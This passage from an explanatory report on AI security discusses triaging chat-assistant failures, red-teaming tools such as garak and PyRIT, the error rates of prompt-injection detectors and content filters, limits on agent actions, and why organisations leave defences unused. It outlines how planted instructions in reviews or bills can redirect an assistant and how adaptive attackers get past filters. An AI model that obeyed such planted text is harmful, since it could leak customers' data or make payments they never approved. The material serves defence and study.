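| Insult | "Inappropriate language", with no severity rating | The team responsible for the assistant's content | The same day |
| Invented refund policy | Poor fit, because "information integrity" covers content created with intent to deceive | Customer service and legal staff, with the developers | Within hours |
| Another customer's order | Critical if an attacker can extract such data without the victim doing anything, important if the victim must click | Security and privacy staff | Immediately |

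The leak comes first because showing the third customer the address can't be undone, and other customers may be seeing strangers' orders at the same time. Security staff can switch off order lookups and leave the rest of the assistant running. The model may not be the cause. If the shop's software fetched the wrong order number, retraining the model wouldn't stop the leak, and Microsoft would assess it under its ordinary rules for information disclosure.

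The false refund policy probably costs the shop more than the insult, though it looks less alarming. If 200 customers a day ask about refunds, one in ten gets the wrong answer and the average order is $60, the shop falsely promises $1,200 in refunds a day. It could send refund questions to human staff until the developers fix the problem, then search the logs for other customers who were promised the same thing. Local law determines whether the shop must honour those promises, so legal staff need to be involved early. A keyword filter might have caught the insult, but it would have missed the refund policy and the stranger's order.

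The insult's urgency depends on the conversation. If the customer spent an hour provoking the assistant, an apology and a routine fix may be enough. If the insult was unprovoked, the content team should replay the conversation a few hundred times to see how often it recurs. An insult to someone who had just mentioned suicide would be as urgent as the leak, and a person should contact that customer straight away.

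Any of the three failures could be caused by an attack. For example, an instruction planted in a product review could make the assistant abusive, or make it state the wrong refund policy or look up the wrong order. Security staff should see all three conversations, even though they take charge of only one. Before anyone changes the assistant's settings, the shop should save the full conversations, the model version and every document the assistant had read.

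## What the available tools can test, block and detect

If the online shop had sent its assistant a few thousand test prompts, it might have found the insults and the invented refund policy before customers did. Free tools can automate such tests. Other tools search for inputs that fool a classifier, limit how much a model reveals about its training data, filter attacks on a running system or check the files a model comes in. Most of them help against only one or two kinds of attack.

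### Searching for inputs that fool a model

A search for adversarial examples needs a trained model, test examples with known answers and a limit on how much each input may change. For an image, the limit might be the largest change allowed to any pixel. For the imaginary bank's loan applications, it might be how far applicants could overstate their savings before a loan officer noticed.

The software takes a test example that the model gets right and makes the small change that most increases the model's error. It repeats this, keeping the total change within the limit, until the model gives a wrong answer or the allowed number of steps runs out. If the software has access to the model's internals, it can use gradients to choose each change. Otherwise it tries changes and keeps the ones that increase the error.

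Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right and the search fails to break. If a fraud model gets 950 of 1,000 payments right and the search breaks 350 of those, its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. The true robust accuracy is at most 60% and may well be lower, because a better search might break another 200 payments.

Simple models allow an exact answer. In the logistic regression model described earlier, the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a weighted sum of facts about the applicant. If applicants can misstate fact i by at most cᵢ, the most they can lower their log-odds is

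Σ |wᵢ| cᵢ.

Suppose the weights are −0.05 for each $1,000 of savings and −0.03 for each $1,000 of income, and applicants can invent up to $10,000 of savings and $5,000 of income without being caught. These lies can lower an applicant's score by at most 0.05 × 10 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.65. If the bank lends to anyone with an estimated default probability below 15%, the lies could get a loan for applicants whose estimate would otherwise be as high as 25%, but no higher. Engineers can rarely calculate this limit exactly for a large neural network, so they usually search for successful attacks instead, and the search may miss some.

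The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free library of such searches that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, it covers evasion, poisoning, model stealing and attacks on the privacy of training data. An engineer supplies a model and test data, gets back altered inputs, and uses them to measure how often the model fails. The early version described in IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* was mainly for image recognition, but the library is now meant to support all common types of data.

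ART tests only the changes that the engineer allows. A search limited to tiny pixel changes would not have produced the phishing pages mentioned earlier, because their makers cropped and masked images.

Work on ART has also slowed. In June 2026 the latest version was still 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, and OpenTrain AI dated the last change to the code to December 2025. In May 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) recorded a flaw in versions up to 1.20.1: one component can run malicious code hidden in a model file that it loads for testing. A team should therefore use an isolated machine when it checks a stranger's model with ART.

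### Automated test prompts

For language models, the equivalent tools send prompts and check the replies. NVIDIA maintains one called garak, now at version 0.18.0. It can test a bare model or a complete application with its guardrails and tools. Its probes send prompts designed to cause a particular failure, and its detectors check each reply for that failure.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes for problems such as prompt injection, leaked data, toxic text and invented facts. The scan report gives a failure rate for each probe, and a separate log lists successful attempts. Users can select probes by OWASP category, though they need to check which edition the labels follow.

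By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, five tries have a 4.9% chance of revealing the failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 tries, as calculated earlier. In NVIDIA's example, one probe produces 840 replies at five per prompt, so it would produce about 50,000 at 299 per prompt.

Microsoft's AI red team built PyRIT, which is better suited to attacks that take several messages. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for manual testing and a framework for building custom attacks. PyRIT's components include targets, datasets, attack strategies, a scoring engine and a memory, according to ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems*. In a typical automated run, one language model reads the target's last reply and writes the next message,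 and another judges whether the attack has worked. The run produces a set of scored conversations.

*PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, warns that these model-generated scores vary between runs and include false positives, so a person should read the conversations before anyone acts on them. The stored conversations may also contain harmful text or leaked data. PyRIT is under active development. Version 1.0 came out in July 2026, version 1.1 in September and version 1.2.1 since then, and scripts written for older versions may no longer work.

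A clean report from either tool means only that the prompts it sent did not succeed during the test. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the text comes from a trusted source and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Each dimension has two categories, so there are 144 possible pairs of categories from different dimensions. Nine well-known benchmarks combined had no example of about 19 of these pairs (13%). When the researchers generated variants of 40 existing test cases to fill such gaps, some attacks that had failed in their original form succeeded.

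More tests would close some of those gaps, but an attacker can also study a defence and design an attack around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that testing can never prove a defence robust, even when every test fails to break it.

### Limiting what a model reveals about one person

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee, although a narrow one. It applies to training methods that involve some randomness. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, let M be the training method and let S be any set of possible trained models. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

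P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

This directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Anna's record was in the training data. Any fixed method of guessing amounts to saying "yes" when the trained model falls in some set S, such as all models whose error on Anna's record is below a threshold. If D contains Anna's record, P[M(D) ∈ S] is the true-positive rate, the chance of a correct "yes". If D′ leaves it out, P[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate, the chance of a wrong "yes". Substituting these into the definition gives

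true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The limit holds for every attack, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who knows every other record. The next table shows the limit for a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

Suppose a debt collector tests 1,000 people whose records were in the bank's training data and 1,000 whose records were not. With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags ten people in the second group can correctly flag at most about 27 in the first, on average. With ε = 8, the formula, e^ε times the false-positive rate, gives a limit of 2,981%, so the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack, though attacks may still fail. At this false-positive rate of 1%, the formula stops being useful once ε reaches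 about 4.6, where e^ε is 100 and the limit is 100%.

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If Anna has 12 monthly records in the data and ε is 1, the guarantee for Anna as a person may be as weak as ε = 12. The guarantee also covers only training data, so it doesn't stop the chat assistant from looking up Anna's account and showing it to a stranger.

To achieve differential privacy, training software usually limits how much each record can affect each update of the model and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups. If a bank publishes the number of customers who missed a payment, one record can change that number by at most one, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to protect the record, where ε is the privacy allowance. At ε = 0.1, the published count will typically be off by about ten. That hardly matters if the true number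 is 50,000, but it makes the figure for a branch with 12 such customers useless. A model likewise has few records from which to learn about a small group, and its training takes many noisy steps that all use up the same privacy allowance.

An engineer can check a claimed ε by attacking the model. The engineer trains it on known records, runs a membership inference attack on those records and on others that were left out, and measures both rates. Rearranging the formula gives

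ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

If the attack finds 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3. A supplier who promised ε = 1 has made a mistake, perhaps in the code that adds the noise. If the attack finds only 2% at the same false-positive rate, the result is consistent with the promise but does not confirm it, because a stronger attack might find more. Samples also need to be large. With 1,000 non-members, a 1% rate is only ten people, so a few more or fewer by chance would noticeably change the result.

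ART includes attacks for this purpose. Version 1.17.0 added some that work without the true labels, according to Safety CLI's *Adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Engineers can run ART's attacks on any model, but if the model lacks differential privacy, they learn only how much those particular attacks reveal.

### Filters for prompts and answers

An input classifier scores each prompt before it reaches the model, and an output classifier scores each answer before it reaches the user. The system blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

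The best published results come from filters with a narrow task. Anthropic built classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a check that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because they only trigger the second check. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that did not block anyone. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a method that got all eight forbidden questions answered in as much detail as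 an unprotected model would give.

Another of their comparisons is less conclusive. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older type of system, and two in 226,000 queries to a system that reads prompts and answers together. The second system's rate was about half the first's, but if the two were equally secure, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

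Prompt injection detectors have a broader task, because a planted instruction can concern anything. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 texts. When set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. The researchers also sent uncertain cases to a language model for review. To miss at most 1% of attacks, they had to send over 91% of all texts, and the system still blocked more than 40% of harmless ones. Each review took nearly four seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the fastest detectors.

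These rates are probably worse than most companies would see in ordinary traffic. Nearly all the harmless texts came from PIDS-Bench, a collection that includes harmless prompts resembling attacks. Shire and Kim, who created the collection, report in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 still blocked about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics, of the kind a bank's customers may write when they report a scam. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and its maximum is 1.) Training on extra harmless examples nearly solved the problem for prompts of the same style but not for prompts from public collections.

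Suspicious words can also make a detector more likely to flag a harmless prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one detector, Granite, flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts that contained one suspicious word and 10.62% of those that contained three.

Small tests can make a filter look better than it is. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compared filters on 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions to a programming tutor, all invented for the test. NeMo Guardrails stopped every attack but also blocked 18 of the harmless questions, and took about 1.5 seconds. Maiorano's own set of rules took 2.5 milliseconds and blocked no harmless questions, but let 46% of the attacks through. With only 111 harmless questions in the test, those rules could still block up to about 2.7% of similar questions.

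Long documents also cause problems for detectors. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on academic papers, résumés and emails. Two flagged every document and two flagged none, so these four were useless for this task. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), by contrast, reports low false-alarm rates on a set of harmless prompts, including 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter. Results for Meta's Prompt Guard vary widely between studies, as these figures from four of them show.

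| Study and text | Version | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GuardrailAgent*, harmless prompts | Prompt Guard | 0.6% | – |
| Maiorano, questions to a tutor | Prompt Guard | 3.6% | 38.5% |
| Lan and colleagues, mixed benchmarks | Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 10.0% | 93.2% |
| *LongPIBench*, long documents | Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 42–98% |
| *LongPIBench*, long documents | Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0% |

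A company can therefore learn little from a supplier's error rates unless the supplier measured them on text like the company's own. The most useful test is probably a few thousand of the company's own harmless messages, plus attacks that fit its system. Filters that look for harmful requests also miss some unsafe prompts and flag some safe ones. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 of these filters and singles out PolyGuard-8B for its low error rates, but PolyGuard-8B still missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. All these figures come from fixed sets of attacks. Attackers who adapt to a filter can get past most filters, as Nasr and colleagues showed for 12 published defences.

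Some defences make answers less useful without blocking anything. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied 279,675 prompts from an online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model. They also sent harmless prompts to the same models. Strict instructions to protect the password made the answers to those prompts shorter and changed their content, even when the model did not refuse, so a team that counts only refusals would miss this effect.

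Combining defences helped in one experiment. Only 14.5% of the attacks triggered all three defences tested, so each caught attacks that others missed. Ending a session after three flagged prompts stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every filter, but it also cut off some honest users. The researchers work for Lakera, which sells such filters, and the defences were protecting a password, a much simpler task than protecting a bank's assistant.

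### Ten thousand alerts a day

Even a good detector can overwhelm the people who read its alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. Each day, those people would have to find about 95 real attacks among roughly 10,000 false alarms.

| | Prompts | Alerts |
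|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 points to a real attack. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 336 hours of work a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If the detector blocks prompts automatically, nobody has to read the alerts, but it also blocks about 10,000 harmless prompts a day.

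Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only five real alerts, so reducing false alarms matters far more. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless prompts. If it flagged 0.05% of them, the same rate at which Anthropic's newer system flagged traffic, there would be 500 false alarms and 16% of the alerts would be real. The 95% detection rate is also optimistic. The best detector in the test by Lan and colleagues caught 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. With that detector, only 12 or 13 of about 10,000 alerts here would be real.

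If two detectors made mistakes independently, adding a second one with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms to about 100 and keep 90 of the real alerts. Their mistakes would probably overlap, since many detectors react to the same suspicious words. If the second detector repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, 3,000 would remain.

Grouping alerts by customer may work better. If 100,000 customers each send ten prompts a day and false alarms are random, only about 11 honest customers will trigger three or more alerts, so someone who tries dozens of attacks from one account would stand out. But customers who often write about fraud would still trigger repeated false alarms, and an attacker who plants one instruction in a bill may need only one attempt.

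### Keeping planted text from causing damage

Other defences are designed to limit the effects of malicious text that reaches the model. The simplest is to mark which text comes from the developer and which from outside, then tell the model to follow instructions only from the developer. The markers go into the same stream of text as everything else, and the model can still ignore them.

Stricter systems use software outside the model to label each piece of text as trusted or untrusted and track those labels through the agent's work. The software blocks sensitive actions that untrusted text has influenced, whether or not it recognises an attack. At the bank, a payment description could appear in a summary but could not determine the recipient of a transfer.

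Chang and colleagues point out gaps in such a system. It may treat a coworker's email as trusted even if the coworker is malicious or someone has taken over the account. An agent may also save a planted instruction in its long-term memory and later read it back as trusted text, so the software must control what enters memory. Strict rules can also interfere with legitimate work. When a customer asks the assistant to pay a bill, the account number comes from the bill, which is untrusted. The bank could ask the customer to confirm the number, but that makes the assistant less convenient.

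Limits on actions work even when nobody knows where the text came from. The bank might allow the assistant to pay only saved recipients, up to $200 a day, and require the customer's approval for anything else. A successful injection could then cost each customer at most $200 a day. One that reached 1,000 customers could still cost $200,000 a day, so the bank would also need a limit on the total. These limits would not stop the assistant from revealing a balance.

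Approval works only if people look at what they approve. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, examined seven AI development tools that can run other software. Several ask for permission before risky steps, and some run programs in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to the computer. The researchers rated the risk low to medium for Claude Desktop, medium to high for Cursor and high for Cline, based partly on published reports of flaws. In Cursor, users tire of clicking and approve many actions at once, and the screen may cut off part of a command. A bank could reduce both problems by asking for approval rarely and always showing the full amount and recipient.

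### Checking data and model files

Attacks can also arrive in a dataset or model that a company downloads. A basic protection is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. A digital signature also shows which organisation approved that version. Software checks whether the file, its signature and the publisher's public key match. This detects tampering after publication, but not a backdoor that the publisher added or failed to notice.

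Some common model file formats can store programs as well as numbers, which is how the flaw in ART arises. Scanners search these files for instructions that would run code. It is safer to use a format that holds only numbers, or to make the loading software reject anything else. None of these measures detects a backdoor in the model's weights, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

A team can record the source, arrival time and fingerprint of each item of training data. If someone later edits a collected web page, its fingerprint will no longer match the recorded one. The record can't show whether the page was already poisoned when the team copied it. It would not catch the fraud ring either, since those payments were real and the bank's own staff labelled them. But if the team discovers the fraud later, it can use the record to find the affected payments and retrain without them.

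ART also includes a method that looks for poisoned training data by comparing the model's internal activity on examples that share a label. Examples with a backdoor trigger often form a separate group, because the model relies on the trigger to classify them rather than on the features it uses for the other examples. The method requires the training data, so engineers can't use it on most downloaded models. Examples from a rare but honest type of customer may also form a separate group and be mistaken for poison.

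The table below lists the main tools for each attack. "Research code" means programs that researchers published with their experiments and that no organisation supports as a product.

| Attack | Testing | Preventing or detecting | Mostly or only research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | ART | Records of data origin, file fingerprints | Detecting poison that looks like honest data |
| Backdoor | ART | Signatures, for tampering after publication only | Finding a hidden trigger in a downloaded model |
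| Evasion | ART | Limits on queries | Guaranteed robustness for large neural networks |
| Membership inference | ART | Differential privacy with a small ε | – |
| Model inversion | ART | Less detailed answers, and in part differential privacy | Defences designed specifically for inversion |
| Model stealing | ART | Limits on queries | Recognising theft from the pattern of queries |
| Prompt injection | garak, PyRIT | Input classifiers, limits on actions, approval | Tracking untrusted text through an agent's work |

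## Why teams leave defences unused

Siva Kumar and colleagues found in their 2020 interviews that most organisations lacked the right tools, so Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners for their 2023 paper to learn why. Several free toolkits for testing models against attacks, including ART, already existed at the time of these interviews, but none of the 21 knew of any. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence against it in place.

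### Asking about the job before asking about security

The researchers recruited people through Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, and paid them $89 for a 90-minute interview. They did not mention security or privacy when recruiting, because that might have attracted people who already cared about them. Participants needed at least a year's experience building predictive models, or gathering data for them, at a company. Their projects included property valuations, call transcripts, sales forecasts and military intelligence.

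The interviewers first asked participants about their education and current projects, and waited to see whether anyone brought up security. To avoid prompting them, the interviewers explained attacks on models only towards the end. But someone who first hears of an attack late in the conversation can only guess what would stop them from defending against it. Much of what participants said about the cost of defences is therefore prediction, whereas they described their training from experience.

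Mink and colleagues chose not to measure how common each barrier was and mostly write "several" or "a few", so their study can show that a barrier exists but not how many companies face it. Freelancers may also know less than permanent staff about what a company's security team does, so a company could have had a defence that its data scientist did not know about.

### Nothing prompts anyone to learn

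More new machine learning methods appear than anyone can follow, so participants mostly learnt what a project, an employer's training course or a degree required. These rarely covered attacks on models. Clients and managers often set the project requirements, and participants doubted that either knew or cared about such attacks. Only one participant, a data scientist in military intelligence who saw attacks "all the time", recalled a task that dealt with them. Even that participant's team had to convince its data suppliers that the danger was real.

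Employers' security courses covered passwords and phishing. One engineer had earned certificates to show large clients that the company took data privacy seriously, but Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in defending models, so a client could not have asked for one. Three participants had come across machine learning security at university and could each name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had heard about it by chance from podcasts or social media, which covered attacks more than defences. Research papers describe defences, but participants found the papers slow to read and hard to apply. The data scientist in military intelligence guessed that only one practitioner in ten could read them.

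Participants relied on colleagues for advice about courses, papers and new technology, but only the data scientist in military intelligence worked with specialists in the security of machine learning. Another participant's company held lunchtime talks where staff presented work that other teams might not know about. The participant told the interviewers that nobody had ever given one on security.

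Clients don't know about the attacks, so they don't ask for defences, and without those requests engineers don't learn about the attacks either.

Several participants also assumed that security had nothing to do with their work. An engineer called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Another participant, who made financial forecasts for a carmaker or its suppliers, knew that training data must not leak but saw no danger "specific to models", although membership inference and model inversion are both such dangers.

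The survey of 12 professionals by Kakkad and colleagues suggests the same, as it found no significant link between a background in machine learning and concern about attacks. But a survey this small could easily miss a real link. The link was close to significant for one of the two measures of that background (p = 0.056, against the usual cut-off of 0.05).

### Tests for accuracy and none for attacks

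Participants routinely measured their models' accuracy, but only one had tested a model against attacks before release. High accuracy is a poor indicator of resistance to attacks, as the earlier fraud model example showed.

Some teams unintentionally ran tests that resembled attacks. One data scientist offered coworkers "a treat" if they could break a new model. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences as inputs. Mink and colleagues think such tests are unlikely to find more sophisticated attacks, especially those that use gradients. They are probably right, but real attackers seem to prefer simple tricks, so the data scientist's challenge may resemble a real attack more than the researchers suggest. Its main weakness is that the coworkers were looking for mistakes and had no reason to think about what a criminal would gain.

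No participant monitored a model for attacks after release. One engineer sometimes compared current data with data from a month earlier, which might reveal crude poisoning. Another participant waited for clients to report errors, which would reveal an attack only after it had done damage. Neither method is likely to catch a single altered loan application.

Misunderstandings led two participants to dismiss attacks that could apply to them. The engineer who compared data each month worked for a company that let outside programs send inputs to its models and receive the answers. The engineer believed that adversarial examples "can only happen on the backend of our company", meaning its internal servers, and so did not find them very worrying. But an attacker can use adversarial examples just by sending inputs to a model, without access to those servers. The engineer was thinking of a different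 attack, in which someone breaks in and modifies stored data.

The other was a data scientist and manager at a bank that trained models on sensitive financial data to predict property prices and credit scores. Clients could submit inputs and see the results. The manager expected the security team to be the "first line of defense" and was "not that concerned". But a dishonest client already has a login and could attempt membership inference without doing anything the security team would find unusual.

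Both participants set a threat aside because they were wrong about what it required, so they never weighed its likelihood against the cost of a defence. Neither case shows that an attack would have succeeded. Mink and colleagues call the engineer's system vulnerable without having tested it, and the bank's clients may have had no reason to attack.

### No one's job

A backdoor can enter through the data that one team collects, go unnoticed while a second team trains the model, and cause harm after a third team deploys it. Participants often saw only one of these stages. A data scientist who trained models on clients' data said, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train." An engineer who supplied data knew little about the models it was for. Several participants also had no contact with security staff. The bank manager had never worked on a project with the security team and said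 they lived in "different sets of worlds".

Only one participant had a team responsible for defending models. The others assigned the job to security staff, IT staff, web developers or the owner of the company. One said, "It's not my problem, actually." A few did more than their job required, such as a software engineer who removed private information from a dataset without being told to, but that helps only while such a person works there.

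Teams also have to weigh defences against deadlines, budgets and accuracy. One engineer said that short deadlines left "no time nor energy" for them. The data scientist in military intelligence thought a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of "millions of dollars a year". An analyst said a bank would refuse to give up accuracy, because every wrong prediction can lose money, and that the security staff should adapt instead. But the engineer with the short deadlines thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could bring down the whole project.

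Many participants said that to add a defence, they would look for a ready-made one, such as a Python package or a function in Google Cloud. Several wanted popular machine learning libraries to include defences, partly because reproducing the results of a research paper is "never straightforward".

The barriers come one after another, so removing one may achieve little. As an invented example, suppose that half of all teams know about the attacks, a fifth of those assess their own risk properly, and 30% of those have the time, money and authority to act. Then only 3% of teams add a defence (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3). If a training course taught every team about the attacks and changed nothing else, the share would rise to 6%. The interviews suggest that most people who learn about the attacks would soon run into the next barrier.

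### What security professionals reported in 2026

Mink and colleagues spoke to people who build models, while the *AI Security Decisions Report*, published in September 2026, covers people who protect them. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive and fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training company, created the report with Sounil Yu, who designed a widely used framework for planning security. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser invited anyone whose job included securing AI to answer ten questions anonymously and pass the survey on to a peer. The SANS Institute also publicised the invitation, and over 300 people responded.

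This method reaches people who follow security news and care enough about the subject to volunteer. It also misses organisations where securing AI is nobody's job, so the survey probably understates how common they are. The survey accompanies Zeltser and Yu's own AI Defense Matrix, a grid of eight kinds of AI asset by six security functions, according to the SANS Institute press release *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026).

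Zeltser reports that respondents most often protected AI with general-purpose security tools and processes they already had. Features from AI and cloud providers came second, controls built in-house third and products made specifically for AI security last. A shortage of AI security products does not seem to be the main reason they came last. Zeltser's catalogue of such products has plenty for finding assets, protecting them and detecting attacks. It has far fewer for responding to attacks, recovering from them and governing AI, all of which depend more on people.

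Three parts of an agent were the least likely to have a dedicated control, meaning one set up for that part in particular:

- The orchestration layer, which connects the model to tools and data
- Runtime data, which includes prompts, retrieved documents and the agent's memory
- The agent's identity, meaning the credentials it uses to get access to other systems

Runtime data and agent identities were also what respondents worried about most. They knew of these dangers, so ignorance can't explain the gap. Companies may be adopting agents faster than their security teams can adapt. It is also possible that people worry most about whatever they have not yet protected. Worry and missing controls would then go together even if the danger were moderate.

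A part without a dedicated control may still be protected. If the imaginary bank manages its assistant's permissions through the same system as its employees', it could truthfully report no dedicated control for the agent's identity. That system may be enough if the assistant has its own account with a payment limit. But if the assistant uses an administrator's account, an attacker who planted an instruction could do anything the administrator can.

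AI-generated code was the most common AI asset, yet fewer than half of the organisations that had it gave it a dedicated control, and almost nobody named it as their main worry. Respondents may reasonably trust their existing tools to check code no matter who wrote it. But Zeltser points out that employees outside engineering now generate code, and their code often bypasses those tools.

### An owner on paper

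Fewer than half of respondents said security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at their organisation. About a quarter said no single leader was, either because several leaders shared accountability (one in eight) or because the organisation had not yet settled who was accountable (another one in eight).

Respondents in organisations that had not settled accountability were about twice as likely as those whose security chief was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. However, the first group is small, at one in eight respondents, or about 38 people if 300 answered. If eight of those 38 had no dedicated control (21%), compared with 14 of 140 in the other group (10%), four different answers in the small group would remove the difference. Even if the difference is real, the lack of an owner may not be the cause, because an organisation that has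 barely started using AI may have neither an owner nor controls.

Other 2026 surveys also found confusion about ownership. In a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, 28% of respondents assigned ultimate responsibility for AI to the board or executives, 18% to the head of information or technology and 13% to the head of security. Another 20% did not know (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026). The share naming the head of security was lower than in Zeltser and Yu's survey, probably because ISACA asked about responsibility for AI in general.

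Appointing a head of AI security doesn't necessarily settle who is accountable for AI. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports that 65% of large organisations have a head of AI security, but that accountability for governing AI remains unsettled. The figures come from IANS, a research and advisory company for security leaders. Experts quoted in TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warn that security chiefs could be blamed for incidents they had no power to prevent. At the imaginary bank, a head of AI security who can't delay the chat assistant's release would be responsible for the risk without being able to reduce it.

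Leaders may also overestimate how much is in place. The SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 people in cybersecurity and IT, and asked a separate group of senior security leaders some of the same questions. Half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. SANS treats the 14-point gap as a real difference in perception because the wording was identical. But the two groups may have worked for different organisations, and both could be right if the leaders' employers were larger.

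### Which barriers from 2023 remain

Comparing the 2023 interviews directly with the 2026 surveys would be misleading. Mink and colleagues spoke to freelance data scientists and engineers, mostly about models that make predictions. Zeltser and Yu surveyed security staff, and many of their questions were about assets such as agents. The two groups could give different answers about the same company. A data scientist at the imaginary bank might say that the loan model has no defence, while a security analyst might count the login page as a defence.

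| Barrier in the 2023 interviews | Evidence from 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible for defending models | About a quarter of respondents report no single owner for AI security decisions | Persists in many organisations |
| Nobody attacks models to test them | 71% of security chiefs had not tested their AI systems | Persists in most organisations |
| No commercial courses on attacks | The SANS Institute has a course on testing AI systems by attacking them | Eased |
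| Ready-made defences are hard to find | Many products exist, but organisations rely on them least | Supply has eased, but use remains low |
| Practitioners have not heard of the attacks | No comparable figure | Unknown |
| Nobody monitors models for attacks | No comparable figure | Unknown |
| Machine learning and security teams work apart | No comparable figure | Unknown |
| Defences cost time, money and accuracy | No comparable figure | Unknown |

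The figure for testing comes from IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, which also reports that 66% of security chiefs have a dedicated AI policy. Briefly's *Businesses are finally asking whether their AI is secure* reports that 64% of business leaders surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2026 outlook said they assessed the security risks of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The testing and assessment figures could both be accurate, because a company can assess a tool by sending its supplier a questionnaire, without ever trying to make the tool fail.

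The most serious gap in the 2026 evidence is about the isolation between developers and security staff, because Mink and colleagues considered it central and security staff alone can't describe it. Researchers could find out whether the two groups still work apart by interviewing a developer and a security analyst at each organisation, as Siva Kumar and colleagues did in 2020, and asking who last spoke to whom and about what.

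### Neglect or sensible economy

Teams may be neglecting a real danger. They may also be spending sensibly on likelier attacks and avoiding defences that cost more than they save. A defence is worth having when

p × L × e > C + n × d × w.

On the left, p is the chance of a successful attack in a year, L is the loss it would cause, and e is the share of that loss the defence prevents. On the right, C is the yearly cost of building and running the defence. The model makes n decisions a year, the defence lowers its accuracy by d, and each extra wrong decision costs w on average.

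In the earlier example of the bank's loan model, the yearly risk from evasion (p × L) was $72,000 when only loan officers could use the model and $240,000 when it was on a public web page. Suppose a defence halves this risk, costs $20,000 a year and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. On 20,000 applications a year, the lower accuracy means 100 more wrong decisions, which cost $60,000 at $600 each. The defence therefore costs $80,000 a year in total. If only loan officers use the model, the defence saves $36,000, so the analyst who refused to give up accuracy would be right to reject it. On the public page it saves $120,000, and the analyst would be wrong.

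A team of specialists is harder to justify. Even on the public page, the four risks in that example add up to $840,000 a year. Specialists who cost $1 million would not pay for themselves even if they stopped every attack. For most small companies, leaving that defence unused seems sensible.

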